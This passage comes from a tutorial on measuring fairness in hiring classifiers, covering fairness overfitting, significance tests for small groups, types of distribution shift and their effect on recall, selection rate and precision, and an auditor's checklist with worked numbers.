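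The number of models compared can be very large. In 2021 the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), a professional body for work psychologists, held a competition to predict employees' performance while encouraging a diverse selection. More than 200 teams submitted over 1,500 models (SIOP, 2021). If 1,500 independent models all had a true gap of 20 points and a standard error of 5.3 points, the smallest measured gap would be about 2 points. The competition could not have revealed discrimination against any real group, because its data on 7,890 Walmart employees had an artificial variable in place of race, sex or age, as Shin and Liu note in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration for Fair Algorithmic Hiring*.

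SIOP's 2018 competition on predicting staff turnover guarded against this kind of selection. The organisers split the test set into halves of 4,046 and 4,045 people. They published weekly rankings based on one half but decided the final standings on the other, to keep teams from "learning" the test set (HumRRO, *Overview of the 2018 SIOP Machine Learning Competition*, 2019).

### Training a model to meet a fairness requirement

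A developer can also build a fairness requirement into training, for example by penalising the model for any gap between groups. The computer then searches a huge number of possible formulas for one that meets the requirement, and it may find one that does so only because of chance patterns in the training data. Researchers call this *fairness overfitting*.

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) measured this effect early on in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, using models that are small by today's standards. They compared two ways to use the same data. The first method used all of it both to fit the model and to enforce the requirement. The second fitted the model on one half and used the other half only to decide how heavily to penalise violations. The table gives the largest violation on the test set, averaged over 100 runs.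 A negative figure means that the model more than met the requirement.

| Data and requirement | Violation, all data used for both | Violation, separate halves | Test error, all data | Test error, separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities: limit on false positive rates | 2.2 points | −0.8 points | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Incomes: limit on differences in selection rate | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 15.6% | 16.9% |
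| COMPAS: limit on differences in recall | 3.8 points | 0.4 points | 35.3% | 37.8% |

In all three cases the models had met the requirement on the data used to enforce it. Holding out a separate half works because training uses it to set only a few numbers, roughly one penalty for each requirement, which leaves little room to overfit it. Cotter and colleagues prove that the violation on new data then depends on the size of the validation set and the number of requirements, however complex the model is. The error rate is higher, though, because the model learns from half as much data. The approach made no difference on a fourth dataset, about matching business listings, and a developer who tries enough settings can still overfit the validation half.

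Results for larger neural networks are more alarming at first sight. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, using about 179,000 images for training and 45,000 for validation. They then added various penalties for unequal treatment of men and women. These are the AUC gaps between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions:

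| Version | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (baseline) | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalized-odds penalty on training data | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equalized-odds penalty on held-out data | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Penalty for unequal average loss, on training data | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

With the equalized-odds penalty, the gap was twelve times as large on the test set as on the validation set, and the test gap was nearly twice the baseline's. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that such penalties can make a network less fair on new data.

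However, the test set had only 234 images, far too few to support that conclusion. If a quarter of them showed a given condition and the network had a true AUC of 0.80 for both sexes, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 0.075, by a standard approximation, and its absolute value would average about 0.06. A network with no true AUC gap between the sexes could therefore easily have produced either the 0.047 or the 0.087.

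Averaging the absolute gaps adds to the problem, because a gap that favors men and one that favors women add up instead of cancelling out. With the equalized-odds penalty, the test AUC was 0.116 higher for men on one condition and 0.094 higher for women on another. Over all five conditions, men's average AUC exceeded women's by 0.025, less than the baseline's 0.035. The test labels may also differ in kind from the validation labels, because radiologists labelled the test images.

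The validation results are more reliable because they come from so many images. On validation, the equalized-odds penalty did not reduce the gap, which was already small. This is disappointing for the method, but much less so than the test figures suggest.

The same paper's experiment with face recognition is more convincing. The network recognised men more accurately than women, so the researchers changed the training to push different women's faces further apart. This cut the accuracy gap on the validation set from 6.3 points to 1.4, but the gap on the test set rose from 4.2 points to 8.1 because accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. The test set had 9,177 photos of 1,000 people, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller network showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and its test gap rose from 4.6 points to 5.6.

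The validation set contained new photos of people who also appeared in the training set, while the test set contained only people who did not. The change had helped the network distinguish women who appeared in its training photos. A developer of a hiring classifier could make the same mistake, since many people apply for several jobs. If one of a person's applications is in the training set and another is in the validation set, the validation results will partly reflect how well the model has memorized that person's details.

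### Which groups are most at risk from overfitting

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on the COMPAS data, once in the ordinary way and once with each of three penalties on differences in selection rate between men and women. They measured overfitting as the gap in new data minus the gap in the training data. All four methods overfitted, most when the training set was small. Compared with ordinary training, some penalties reduced the overfitting slightly and others increased it, in certain cases doubling it.

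They also prove upper limits on how much larger the gap can be, on average, in new data. For selection rates, the limit depends on how much the model's output reveals about the particular people it was trained on, and on a term for the size of the groups:

1 / (*n*_A + 2) + 1 / (*n*_B + 2)

Here *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of people in groups A and B. For a given total, the sum is smallest when the groups are the same size. If one group is very small, adding people to the other hardly reduces the sum.

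For equalized odds, the limit depends instead on the smallest combination of group and label. If Model 1's 1,500 applicants were a training set, the smallest combination would be the 100 qualified people in group B. They are only 7% of the data, but they largely determine how confident a developer can be that a model that satisfies equalized odds in training will also satisfy it on other data. The standard error of the recall gap also comes mostly from these 100 people.

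This led Laakom and colleagues to balance the small batches of data from which a neural network learns, making each one half men and half women. With 2,500 training examples, balancing reduced the test gap in selection rates from 2.6 points to 0.3 for one method and from 9.8 to 0.8 for another, but only from 13.6 to 12.6 for a third. These figures are the test gaps themselves, so they don't show whether balancing reduced overfitting or just made the penalties more effective. Either would be useful to a developer, but balancing makes the network reuse the same few people more often, and it can't supply the variety of a larger sample.

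### Testing for gaps in small groups

Auditors often compare every gap with one fixed cutoff, such as 10 percentage points, whether a group has 10 people or 10,000. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) divided the COMPAS data at random into training and test sets 20 times, trained a model each time, and compared the selection rates of groups defined by combinations of race, age and sex. For one small group, a 10-point cutoff indicated unfairness in about half of the 20 divisions, so an auditor's verdict would have depended on which random division was used.

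They recommend a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group. The auditor counts the people selected and rejected, both in the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor calculates an ordinary interval like those for Model 1 and checks whether it includes zero. If any count is smaller, the auditor uses a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely and then draws thousands of rates that are plausible given the counts. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps form the interval.

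In all 20 divisions, the test found too little evidence of a gap for the small group. The test can also detect problems that a fixed cutoff misses. In income data, a large group had a gap under 10 points that was too big to be due to chance.

The same method works for recall. In the tutorial's invented hiring data, the classifier found 9 of 14 qualified non-binary applicants. If we assume beforehand that every recall value is equally likely, those counts give an interval of roughly 38% to 84%. The recall for men, 81%, falls inside it, so we can't tell from these data whether the classifier treats qualified non-binary applicants worse than qualified men.

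Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a classifier rejects half of all applicants, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of 10 only if at least 9 are rejected. When the classifier rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. The minimum group size rises steeply as the rejection rate approaches 100%. At the company in the ICO's report with 10,000 applications for 100 places, the same reasoning gives a minimum of about 370 people, so the test would not detect a disadvantage even if every member of a group of 300 were rejected.

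A finding of "no significant gap" may mean only that the group was small. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, treat this as a question of who should bear the burden of proof. They replace the comparison between groups with a minimum standard that the model must meet for everyone, and describe two ways to test it. An *optimist* presumes that the model meets the standard unless the data show otherwise, while a *pessimist* presumes that it fails until the data show that it passes.

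Suppose the standard is a recall of at least 70%. The optimist adds 1.64 standard errors to each group's recall and objects only if the result is below 70%. The pessimist subtracts 1.64 standard errors and approves only if the result is above 70%.

| Group | Measured recall | Optimist's figure | Pessimist's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 400 qualified | 80% | 83%: passes | 77%: passes |
| B, 100 qualified | 60% | 68%: fails | 52%: fails |
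| B, if only 20 were qualified | 60% | 78%: passes | 42%: fails |
| A third group, 20 qualified | 80% | 95%: passes | 65%: fails |

In the third row, the vendor passes the optimist's test because it has less data, even though group B's recall is just as poor as before. In the last row, the model fails the pessimist's test even though it may serve the group as well as it serves group A. The model would pass if the group had 44 qualified people and the same recall.

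An older approach multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population before comparing it with a limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. If the limit is 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass. A vendor could also make its results look better by collecting less data on a group that its model serves badly.

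Selection also causes problems when an auditor tests many groups, because it can make a model look less fair than it is. Himmelreich and colleagues show that a fairly modest list of attributes, including ethnicity and nationality, produces 2,592 combinations in Europe. If an auditor tested 100 groups at the usual 5% level, about five would appear to be treated unfairly even if the model treated all of them alike. The worst-looking group's gap will also tend to be exaggerated, for the same reason that the best-looking model's gap is too small. The auditor can compensate by requiring stronger evidence for each group, but that makes real discrimination against small groups even harder to detect.

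In hiring, the pessimist's test seems the better default for large vendors, because they can pool results from many employers and only they can collect the missing data. It is less reasonable for a single employer with a few hundred applicants, which would fail the test for nearly every minority group no matter how good its classifier was.

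## Distribution shift and how it moves each metric

Two samples from the same population can differ by chance, but validation and test sets often come from different populations. A developer might validate a classifier on last year's applicants and test it on this year's, or validate it on current employees and test it on applicants. Any difference between the two populations is called a *distribution shift*. It can change a gap between groups by 20 points even when the samples are very large and the classifier is unchanged, and it affects some metrics much more than others.

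### Four kinds of shift

The definitions in this table follow Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares (demographic shift) | Each group's share of the applicants | Everything within each group | The employer advertises on a site with more women, who resemble the women who applied before |
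| Base rates (label shift) | The share of a group's applicants who are qualified | How the qualified and the unqualified in each group look | A competitor closes, and its staff, who resemble earlier qualified applicants, join the pool |
| Features (*covariate shift*) | The mix of features in a group | The chance that someone with given features is qualified | More people apply from unconventional careers |
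| Link between features and performance (*concept shift*) | The chance that someone with given features is qualified | The mix of features | The job changes, and experience with an old software package no longer helps |

Base-rate shift and covariate shift are easy to confuse because both change the mix of features among a group's applicants. If a larger share of the applicants are qualified, the features that qualified people tend to have also become more common. After a base-rate shift, though, a typical qualified applicant looks the same as before, which may not be true after a covariate shift.

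Real shifts are rarely this tidy. Barrainkua and colleagues think that most of them combine several kinds.

### When only the groups' shares change

Model 1's pool had 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. Suppose the next pool has 500 from A and 1,000 from B, but the makeup of each group is unchanged. Each group's metrics stay the same, and so do the gaps between them. But the overall selection rate falls from 36% to 28%, and overall recall falls from 76% to 70%, because more of the applicants, including the qualified ones, now come from group B, where both rates are lower.

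Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that the overall selection rate changes linearly with the groups' shares, with a slope equal to the gap in selection rates. Here group B's share rises by about 33 percentage points, so the overall rate falls by a third of the 24-point gap, or 8 points. An employer's overall recall may therefore drop even though its classifier is no worse for either group than it was last year.

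### How a base-rate shift can reverse the choice of model

Now suppose the developer is choosing between Model 1 and a stricter classifier, Model 2, which could be Model 1 with a higher threshold. In group B, Model 1 has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, while Model 2 has a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 4%. The validation and test sets each contain 500 people from group B, but the group's base rate is 20% in the validation set and 50% in the test set.

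| Group B | Model 1, validation | Model 2, validation | Model 1, test | Model 2, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people recommended | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 150 of 250 | 100 of 250 |
| Unqualified people recommended | 40 of 400 | 16 of 400 | 25 of 250 | 10 of 250 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84.8% | 75% | 68% |

On the validation set, Model 2 misses 20 more qualified people than Model 1 but makes 24 fewer wrong recommendations, for a total of four fewer errors. On the test set, it misses 50 more qualified people and makes only 15 fewer wrong recommendations, for a total of 35 more errors. A developer who chose by validation accuracy would have picked the less accurate model for the test population, although neither model changed.

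The order flips where the two differences cancel out:

base rate × (0.60 − 0.40) = (1 − base rate) × (0.10 − 0.04)

The two models are equally accurate when group B's base rate is 0.06 / 0.26, or about 23%, so a rise of just over 3 points would make Model 1 more accurate than Model 2. Model 2's lead of four people is also small enough to be sampling error. A comparison of recall would have come out the same on both sets, and so would a comparison of false positive rates. The developer would still have to decide how many wasted interviews a missed candidate is worth, but that decision wouldn't depend on a base rate that was about to change.

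The same shift also changes how Model 1 appears to treat the two groups. Group A's figures stay the same:

| Model 1 | Group A | Group B, base rate 20% | Group B, base rate 50% | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20 points | 20 points |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Selection rate | 44% | 20% | 35% | 24 points | 9 points |
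| Accuracy | 80% | 84% | 75% | −4 points | 5 points |
| Precision | 73% | 60% | 86% | 13 points | −13 points |

The accuracy gap and the precision gap both change sign. The impact ratio rises from 0.45 to 0.795, which rounds to 0.80 but is one recommendation short of four-fifths. Model 1 still misses qualified people in group B at twice the rate in group A, and the number it misses has grown from 40 to 100. An auditor who saw only selection rates would not see these errors and would think that the model had become much fairer.

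### Why recall survives a base-rate shift

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that this pattern is general. In this kind of shift, base rates may change by different amounts in different groups, but within each group, the feature distributions of qualified and unqualified people each stay the same. A fixed classifier with fixed thresholds then keeps the same recall, false positive rate and AUC in each group, so if it satisfied equal opportunity or equalized odds before the shift, it still does afterwards.

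A score is calculated from features. If the qualified people in group B have the same mix of features as before, they also have the same mix of scores, so recall, the share of them who score above a given threshold, stays the same. By the same argument, the false positive rate stays the same if the unqualified people also have the same mix of features as before. AUC then stays the same too, because it compares the score of a random qualified person with that of a random unqualified person.

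Cross-group AUCs stay fixed for the same reason, but the overall AUC can move because it is an average whose weights depend on the share of each group that is qualified. In the sixteen-person example from the section on AUC, the overall AUC was 0.86. If three-quarters of group A and one-quarter of group B were qualified, instead of half of each, it would be 0.90, even though the classifier would rank each type of pair just as well as before.

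The selection rate mixes qualified and unqualified people, so it does depend on the base rate:

selection rate = false positive rate + base rate × (recall − false positive rate)

For Model 1 in group B, the selection rate is 10% plus half the base rate, so each 10-point rise in the base rate adds 5 points to the selection rate. The better a classifier separates qualified from unqualified people, the more its selection rate changes with the base rate.

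Precision also changes with the base rate, but unevenly. Model 1's precision in group B would be 24% at a base rate of 5%, 60% at 20%, 86% at 50% and 96% at 80%. A small change in the base rate therefore changes precision most when qualified applicants are rare, as they usually are in screening.

Asiaee and Aryan also ask whether equal selection rates could survive a base-rate shift. Suppose a developer lowers group B's threshold until Model 1 selects 44% of each group. With the scores used earlier, group B's recall would then be 84% and its false positive rate 34%. Subtracting the selection-rate formula before the shift from the formula after it shows that the rates stay equal only if

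change in A's base rate × (A's recall − A's false positive rate) = change in B's base rate × (B's recall − B's false positive rate)

Recall minus the false positive rate is 0.6 for group A and 0.5 for group B. If group A's base rate rises by 10 percentage points, group B's has to rise by exactly 12 to keep the gap in selection rates unchanged. The gap is unaffected by base rates only when recall equals the false positive rate in both groups, as in a lottery, but such a classifier is useless.

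A remark in the paper suggests that selection rates also stay equal if every group's base rate changes in the same proportion, but this contradicts the theorem. If both base rates rose by a quarter, from 40% to 50% and from 20% to 25%, the selection rates would be 50% and 46.5%.

Similarly, precision stays equal between the groups only if the odds of being qualified (the base rate divided by one minus the base rate) change by the same factor in both.

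### How far to rely on the theorem

Asiaee and Aryan checked the formulas on artificial data. As they varied the base rates, the recall gap and the false-positive gap together stayed at about 3 points, while the selection-rate gap ranged from almost zero to more than 20 points. They also resampled census income data to create three shifts, in which the selection-rate gap was 15, 19 and 22 points. Because they built these shifts to satisfy their own assumption, the results confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about whether real applicant pools change this way.

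The assumption is most plausible when being qualified causes the features. A disease causes its symptoms, so patients with the disease may look much the same even as it spreads. Scores on a reasoning test are somewhat similar, since ability affects the score. But degrees and years of experience help make people able to do a job. If more people in a group become qualified because they took a new course, the typical qualified applicant will look different.

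The theorem also assumes a fixed threshold, which many employers don't have. At a threshold of 0.5, Model 1 recommended 540 people from the original pool, and it would recommend 615 after group B's base rate rises to 50%. A recruiter who can interview only 540 has to raise the threshold, so recall falls in at least one group and probably in both. Each group's AUC would stay the same, but the recall gap could grow or shrink.

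An employer that wants equal selection rates can reset the thresholds for each new applicant pool. Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating the new base rates from unlabelled applicants and then picking a threshold for each group. In one of their artificial datasets, this cut the selection-rate gap from 10.6 points to 2.0. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to about 81%, and the sum of the recall and false-positive gaps grew from 3 points to 15. Title VII would forbid a US employer from using separate thresholds by race or sex.

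A vendor could instead state in advance how far the gap might move. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives such limits. When the base rates of two groups shift, the selection-rate gap can grow by at most the sum of two terms, one for each group. Each term is the size of the change in the group's base rate multiplied by (recall minus false positive rate) for that group. If neither base rate moves by more than 10 points, Model 1's gap can grow by at most 6 + 5 = 11 points, from 24 to 35. This limit is more useful to a client than a single figure from last year's applicants, but someone still has to justify the 10-point assumption.

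### When applicants have different features

Recall is no longer protected from change under covariate shift. Suppose a developer validates a classifier on 500 employees from group B, most of whom had conventional careers. The test set has 500 applicants from group B, most with unconventional careers, and the employer gives them all a trial so that it can label them.

| Group B | Employees, conventional | Employees, unconventional | Applicants, conventional | Applicants, unconventional |
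|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Qualified | 120 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Qualified and recommended | 108 | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 72 | 8 | 24 | 16 |

In both sets, 40% of people with conventional careers are qualified, and the classifier finds 90% of those qualified people. Among people with unconventional careers, 15% are qualified, and the classifier finds 40% of those. But recall for the whole group is 80% (120 of 150) among the employees in the validation set and 60% (60 of 100) among the applicants in the test set. If group A's recall is 80% in both sets, the recall gap is zero in validation and 20 points in the test.

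The other metrics don't reveal the problem. Accuracy rises from 78% to 84% because fewer applicants are qualified and the classifier rejects most people with unconventional careers. Precision stays at 60% because it is 60% for both kinds of career. A developer who noticed only that the base rate had fallen from 30% to 20% might assume a base-rate shift and expect recall to stay the same.

The move from employees to applicants is rarely this simple. As the section on labels explained, managers may also have hired on qualities missing from the records, in which case the link between features and performance also differs between the two groups. The pymetrics classifiers described earlier learned to separate current staff from random profiles in a database. The developer chose the ratio of staff to random profiles, so accuracy or precision measured on such data wouldn't carry over to real applicants,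 even if recall did.

Iommi, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment*, simulated a covariate shift in one feature. They generated batches of 1,000 CVs, half of them from men, and 300 job offers. A formula scored each candidate on education, experience, skills and whether their preferred working hours matched the job's. Gender affected only the preferred hours. About 87% of the jobs were full-time, and initially 76% of the men and 41% of the other candidates wanted full-time work.

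The researchers then changed those preferences while keeping the scoring formula the same. When almost none of the women and non-binary candidates wanted full-time work, men dominated the top of the rankings. When the two groups had the same preferences, they reached the top at about equal rates. When the men's preferences moved towards part-time work, women and non-binary candidates began to have the advantage in the rankings. None of this happened when the formula gave working hours no weight. The scores came from an assumed formula, so the size of the effect means little, but the mechanism would apply to any classifier that uses a feature whose distribution changes in one group. Whether a resulting gap is unfair depends on whether the job really needs those hours.

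### When features stop predicting performance

In a concept shift, applicants' features stay the same, but the chance that an applicant with given features is qualified changes. The classifier's recommendations and selection rates stay the same because they depend only on the features. Accuracy, precision, recall and AUC can change because they also depend on the labels.

A change in the standard for a positive label has this effect. Suppose the employer starts to count a "satisfactory" rating as good performance as well as an "excellent" one. In group B, 150 of the 400 people whom it used to consider unqualified now count as qualified, and Model 1 had recommended 35 of them. The base rate rises from 20% to 50%, just as in the earlier example, but the other results are very different:

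| Model 1, group B | Original | Base-rate shift | Lower standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Precision | 60% | 86% | 95% |

Recall falls because the newly qualified people are weaker candidates, and Model 1 rejects most of them. So a higher base rate alone doesn't imply that recall will stay the same.

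Chatbot use by applicants can cause covariate shift and concept shift at the same time. Suppose a crude classifier recommends everyone whose cover letter is well written. In group B, 100 people write good letters, of whom 60 are qualified, and 400 write poor ones, of whom 40 are qualified. The classifier has the same recall and false positive rate in group B as Model 1. Then half of the qualified and half of the unqualified people who wrote poor letters start using a chatbot, and their letters become good. The number of good letters rises from 100 to 300, which is the covariate shift, and the share of their writers who are qualified falls from 60% to 27%, which is the concept shift.

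Recall rises to 80% because 20 more qualified applicants pass with the help of the chatbot. If group A's applicants write as they did before, the recall gap disappears. But the false positive rate in group B rises from 10% to 55%, and the recruiter now has 300 recommendations to read instead of 100. An auditor who tracked only recall would record an improvement, even though the classifier had become worse at distinguishing qualified applicants from unqualified ones. The effect on a real classifier would depend on how much it relies on writing and on which applicants use chatbots.

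People can also change their features in ways that make them better at the job. Chen and colleagues model people just below a threshold who try to get above it, and assume that they really improve, as when someone learns from a course. The relationship between features and performance then stays the same, so this is only a covariate shift. By contrast, a cover letter written by a chatbot is much weaker evidence of how the applicant would perform.

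For one group, a fixed classifier and a fixed threshold, the four shifts have these effects:

| Shift | Selection rate | Recall and false positive rate | Precision and accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Base rates | Moves | Fixed | Can move | Fixed |
| Features | Can move | Can move | Can move | Can move |
| Link between features and performance | Fixed | Can move | Can move | Can move |

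### Evidence from census data

Early work on the problem covered medicine as well as employment and income. Asiaee and Aryan cite Schrouff and colleagues, who in 2022 examined whether fairness holds under distribution shift in clinical applications. Much of the other evidence comes from US census surveys, which have millions of records, so chance has little effect on the results.

In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Frances Ding and colleagues trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they trained a model on data from one state and tested it on the other 49, its accuracy and its gap in selection rates between racial groups varied a lot. Adjusting the thresholds to equalize selection rates in the home state did not guarantee equal rates elsewhere. A vendor that validates a hiring tool in one labor market should therefore expect different gaps in another.

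Changes over time were smaller. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the selection-rate gap hardly changed, with or without an adjustment for fairness.

Chen and colleagues used the same surveys to examine the type of shift. Features such as race and working hours shifted far more between states than the income label did, which they took as a sign of covariate shift. Between 2014 and 2018, the label shifted far more than the features, and they treated this as a base-rate shift.

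The second conclusion is doubtful. Occupation and education predict income, so a base-rate shift should have changed the mix of features too. The labels changed while the features barely did, which looks more like a concept shift. Rising wages would cause one, because the threshold stayed at $50,000 and people in the same jobs became more likely to earn more than that. This would also explain why selection rates held steady while accuracy slipped. If so, the stability reported in *Retiring Adult* is less reassuring, because recall gaps could still have changed. That stability also isn't universal, since Chen and colleagues found that the selection-rate gap between women and men could widen in individual states over the same four years.

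Taturyan and colleagues trained income models in California and tested them in 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents were white. If the states differed only in their racial mix, the slope of the overall selection rate against the white share would equal the gap in selection rates between the groups. An ordinary model had an average gap of 12 points, but its fitted slope implied a change of only 4 points between a state with no white residents and an all-white state. A model adjusted to equalize selection rates had a gap of 4 points, but its slope implied a change of 22 points. The states must also differ in other ways, such as jobs and wages, and these differences mattered more than the racial mix for the adjusted model.

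Their method is designed to keep the overall selection rate near a chosen level whatever the groups' shares. In each model's worst state, the overall selection rate was 1.5 points from that level for their method, 3.2 for the ordinary model and 6.9 for the adjusted one. The method also had a smaller average gap than the ordinary model (5 points) and slightly higher accuracy. However, a stable overall selection rate is mainly a convenience for employers, and applicants have more reason to care about the gap.

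Training for equal recall may not help much in a new place either. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) tests models trained on Californian data to predict who has public health insurance. In all eight states tested, three established fairness methods had almost the same balance of recall between women and men as a plain model. The paper's own method was more balanced in every state. Coverage rates were already very similar across groups, which made this a fairly easy case, so the established methods may have had little to correct.

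### Evidence from hiring

Records from real recruiters over several years are rare. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The records cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would only have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. If men had the higher rate in both years and the groups were about equal in size, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9. So women's relative position probably improved.

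The reason is unclear. Galdón-Clavell suggests that more people were competing for each vacancy, which would explain the lower rates but not why women's rates fell less than men's. The audit found no record that anyone had retrained a model or tried to reduce the gap, but the platform, the staff's habits, the vacancies and the candidates could all have changed. The data don't include skills or experience, so nobody can calculate recall or tell whether the women in the later pool were more often qualified. Nearly a quarter of the records also lack gender. The audit is good evidence that a gap measured in one year can be badly out of date five years later, but it does little to identify which kind of shift caused the change.

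An experiment can control the shift. In *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023), part of the article by Zhang and colleagues discussed earlier, the researchers deliberately made the training data differ from the test data. The data were interview transcripts and questionnaire answers from 2,501 applicants to a US service company. The label was whether the company had passed the applicant at screening. It passed 60% of white, 46% of Black and 37% of Hispanic applicants.

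The researchers copied successful Black and Hispanic applicants in the training data, or generated artificial ones like them, until all three groups had the same pass rate. In some versions they went further and gave the minority groups a higher one. This is an artificial base-rate shift between training and test data, because the test data kept the original pass rates. They hoped that models trained on the altered data would select more minority applicants. These are the results for the most accurate model with each kind of input, when it selected half of the applicants in the test data:

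| Input | Training data | Accuracy | Impact ratio, Black to white | Impact ratio, Hispanic to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Original | 60.2% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Questionnaire | Equal pass rates | 58.7% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Interview | Original | 69.6% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Interview | Equal pass rates | 69.7% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Both | Original | 70.6% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Both | Equal pass rates | 69.3% | 0.75 | 0.65 |

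Models trained on data with an impact ratio of 1 produced ratios between 0.65 and 0.75 on the test data. Across all 9,702 models, moving the training ratio from 0.6 to 1.4 raised the average test ratio by only 0.04 to 0.16, and accuracy tended to fall slightly. One likely reason is that race was not an input to the models, so the extra successes could influence them only through answers that Black and Hispanic applicants gave more often than white applicants.

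The theorem about recall doesn't apply to this comparison, because it is about a fixed classifier, and Hickman and colleagues trained a new classifier on each version of the data. Their labels are the company's own decisions, so lower accuracy means the classifier agrees less often with the company's screeners, not necessarily that it selects worse hires.

Leaving the test data unaltered was the right choice. If a developer duplicated the records of qualified group B applicants in Model 1's validation set until group B's base rate matched group A's 40%, the impact ratio on that set would rise from 0.45 to 0.68. The classifier would not have changed, and its impact ratio on applicants like the original ones would still be 0.45.

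## How to find out why validation and test results differ

Chance, repeated selection and distribution shift can each make a classifier look worse on the test set than on the validation set, and they need different responses. If the cause is chance, the developer needs more data. If it is selection, the validation result was too good and the test result should replace it. If the applicants changed, both results may be right, but for different populations. An auditor can usually narrow down the cause by working through these steps in order:

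1. Freeze the model and the threshold, then score both datasets again with the saved version. If someone retrained the model or moved the threshold between the two evaluations, that may be the whole explanation.
2. Rebuild each group's confusion table from the individual records, and check that both datasets define the groups and the label in the same way.
3. Calculate a 95% interval for every difference between the datasets.
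4. Ask how many models, settings and thresholds the developer compared on the validation set, since picking the best-looking one makes its validation results too good.
5. Compare each group's base rate in the two datasets.
6. Reweight the validation results to the test set's base rates and see how much of the difference disappears.
7. Look for the cause of whatever remains. The applicants' features may have changed, or the link between features and performance, or the way the employer assigns labels.

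The easy checks come first because an auditor who starts with the last step can nearly always find some feature that changed, whether or not the change affected the results.

### A worked case

In the last section, Model 2 had an accuracy of 84.8% for the 500 group B applicants in the validation set. Suppose its accuracy is only 62% on a test set of 500. In the test set, 250 people are qualified, and Model 2 recommends 80 of them and 20 of the unqualified people.

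| Model 2, group B | Validation | Validation, reweighted | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| False negatives | 60 | 150 | 170 |
| False positives | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| True negatives | 384 | 240 | 230 |
| Base rate | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 84.8% | 68% | 62% |
| Recall | 40% | 40% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Precision | 71% | 91% | 80% |

If the first two steps turn up no mistakes, the 22.8-point fall in accuracy needs another explanation. Its standard error is 2.7 points, so chance can't explain it. Selecting the model by its validation accuracy can't explain much of it either. Model 2's validation accuracy in group B has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the developer had picked whichever of two equally good models scored higher on validation, that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about 0.9 points on average. Even with the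 best of 100 such models, the overstatement would average only about 4 points.

The base rate rose from 20% in validation to 50% in the test. To reweight the validation set, the auditor counts each qualified person 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times and each unqualified person 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times, which gives the middle column. Accuracy there is 68%, so the change in base rate accounts for 84.8 − 68 = 16.8 points of the fall. The other 6 points come from changed error rates. Half the test applicants are qualified, so the 8-point drop in recall lowers accuracy by 4 points, and the 4-point rise in the false positive rate lowers it by 2.

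Those 6 points may be partly or wholly due to chance, since the interval around them runs from roughly 0 to 12. The drop in recall is about 1.4 standard errors. The rise in the false positive rate is borderline at about 2.0 standard errors, and an auditor who checks two rates has about a 9% chance of seeing at least one difference that large when nothing has changed.

Labelling more test applicants wouldn't settle the question about recall. The validation figure is based on only 100 qualified people, so its standard error alone is 4.9 points. Even with an unlimited test set, the 8-point drop would be only 1.6 standard errors. The validation set would need about 330 qualified people from group B for the drop to reach two standard errors.

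The higher base rate alone should have raised precision from 71% to 91%. It rose only to 80%, which a vendor might still present as an improvement.

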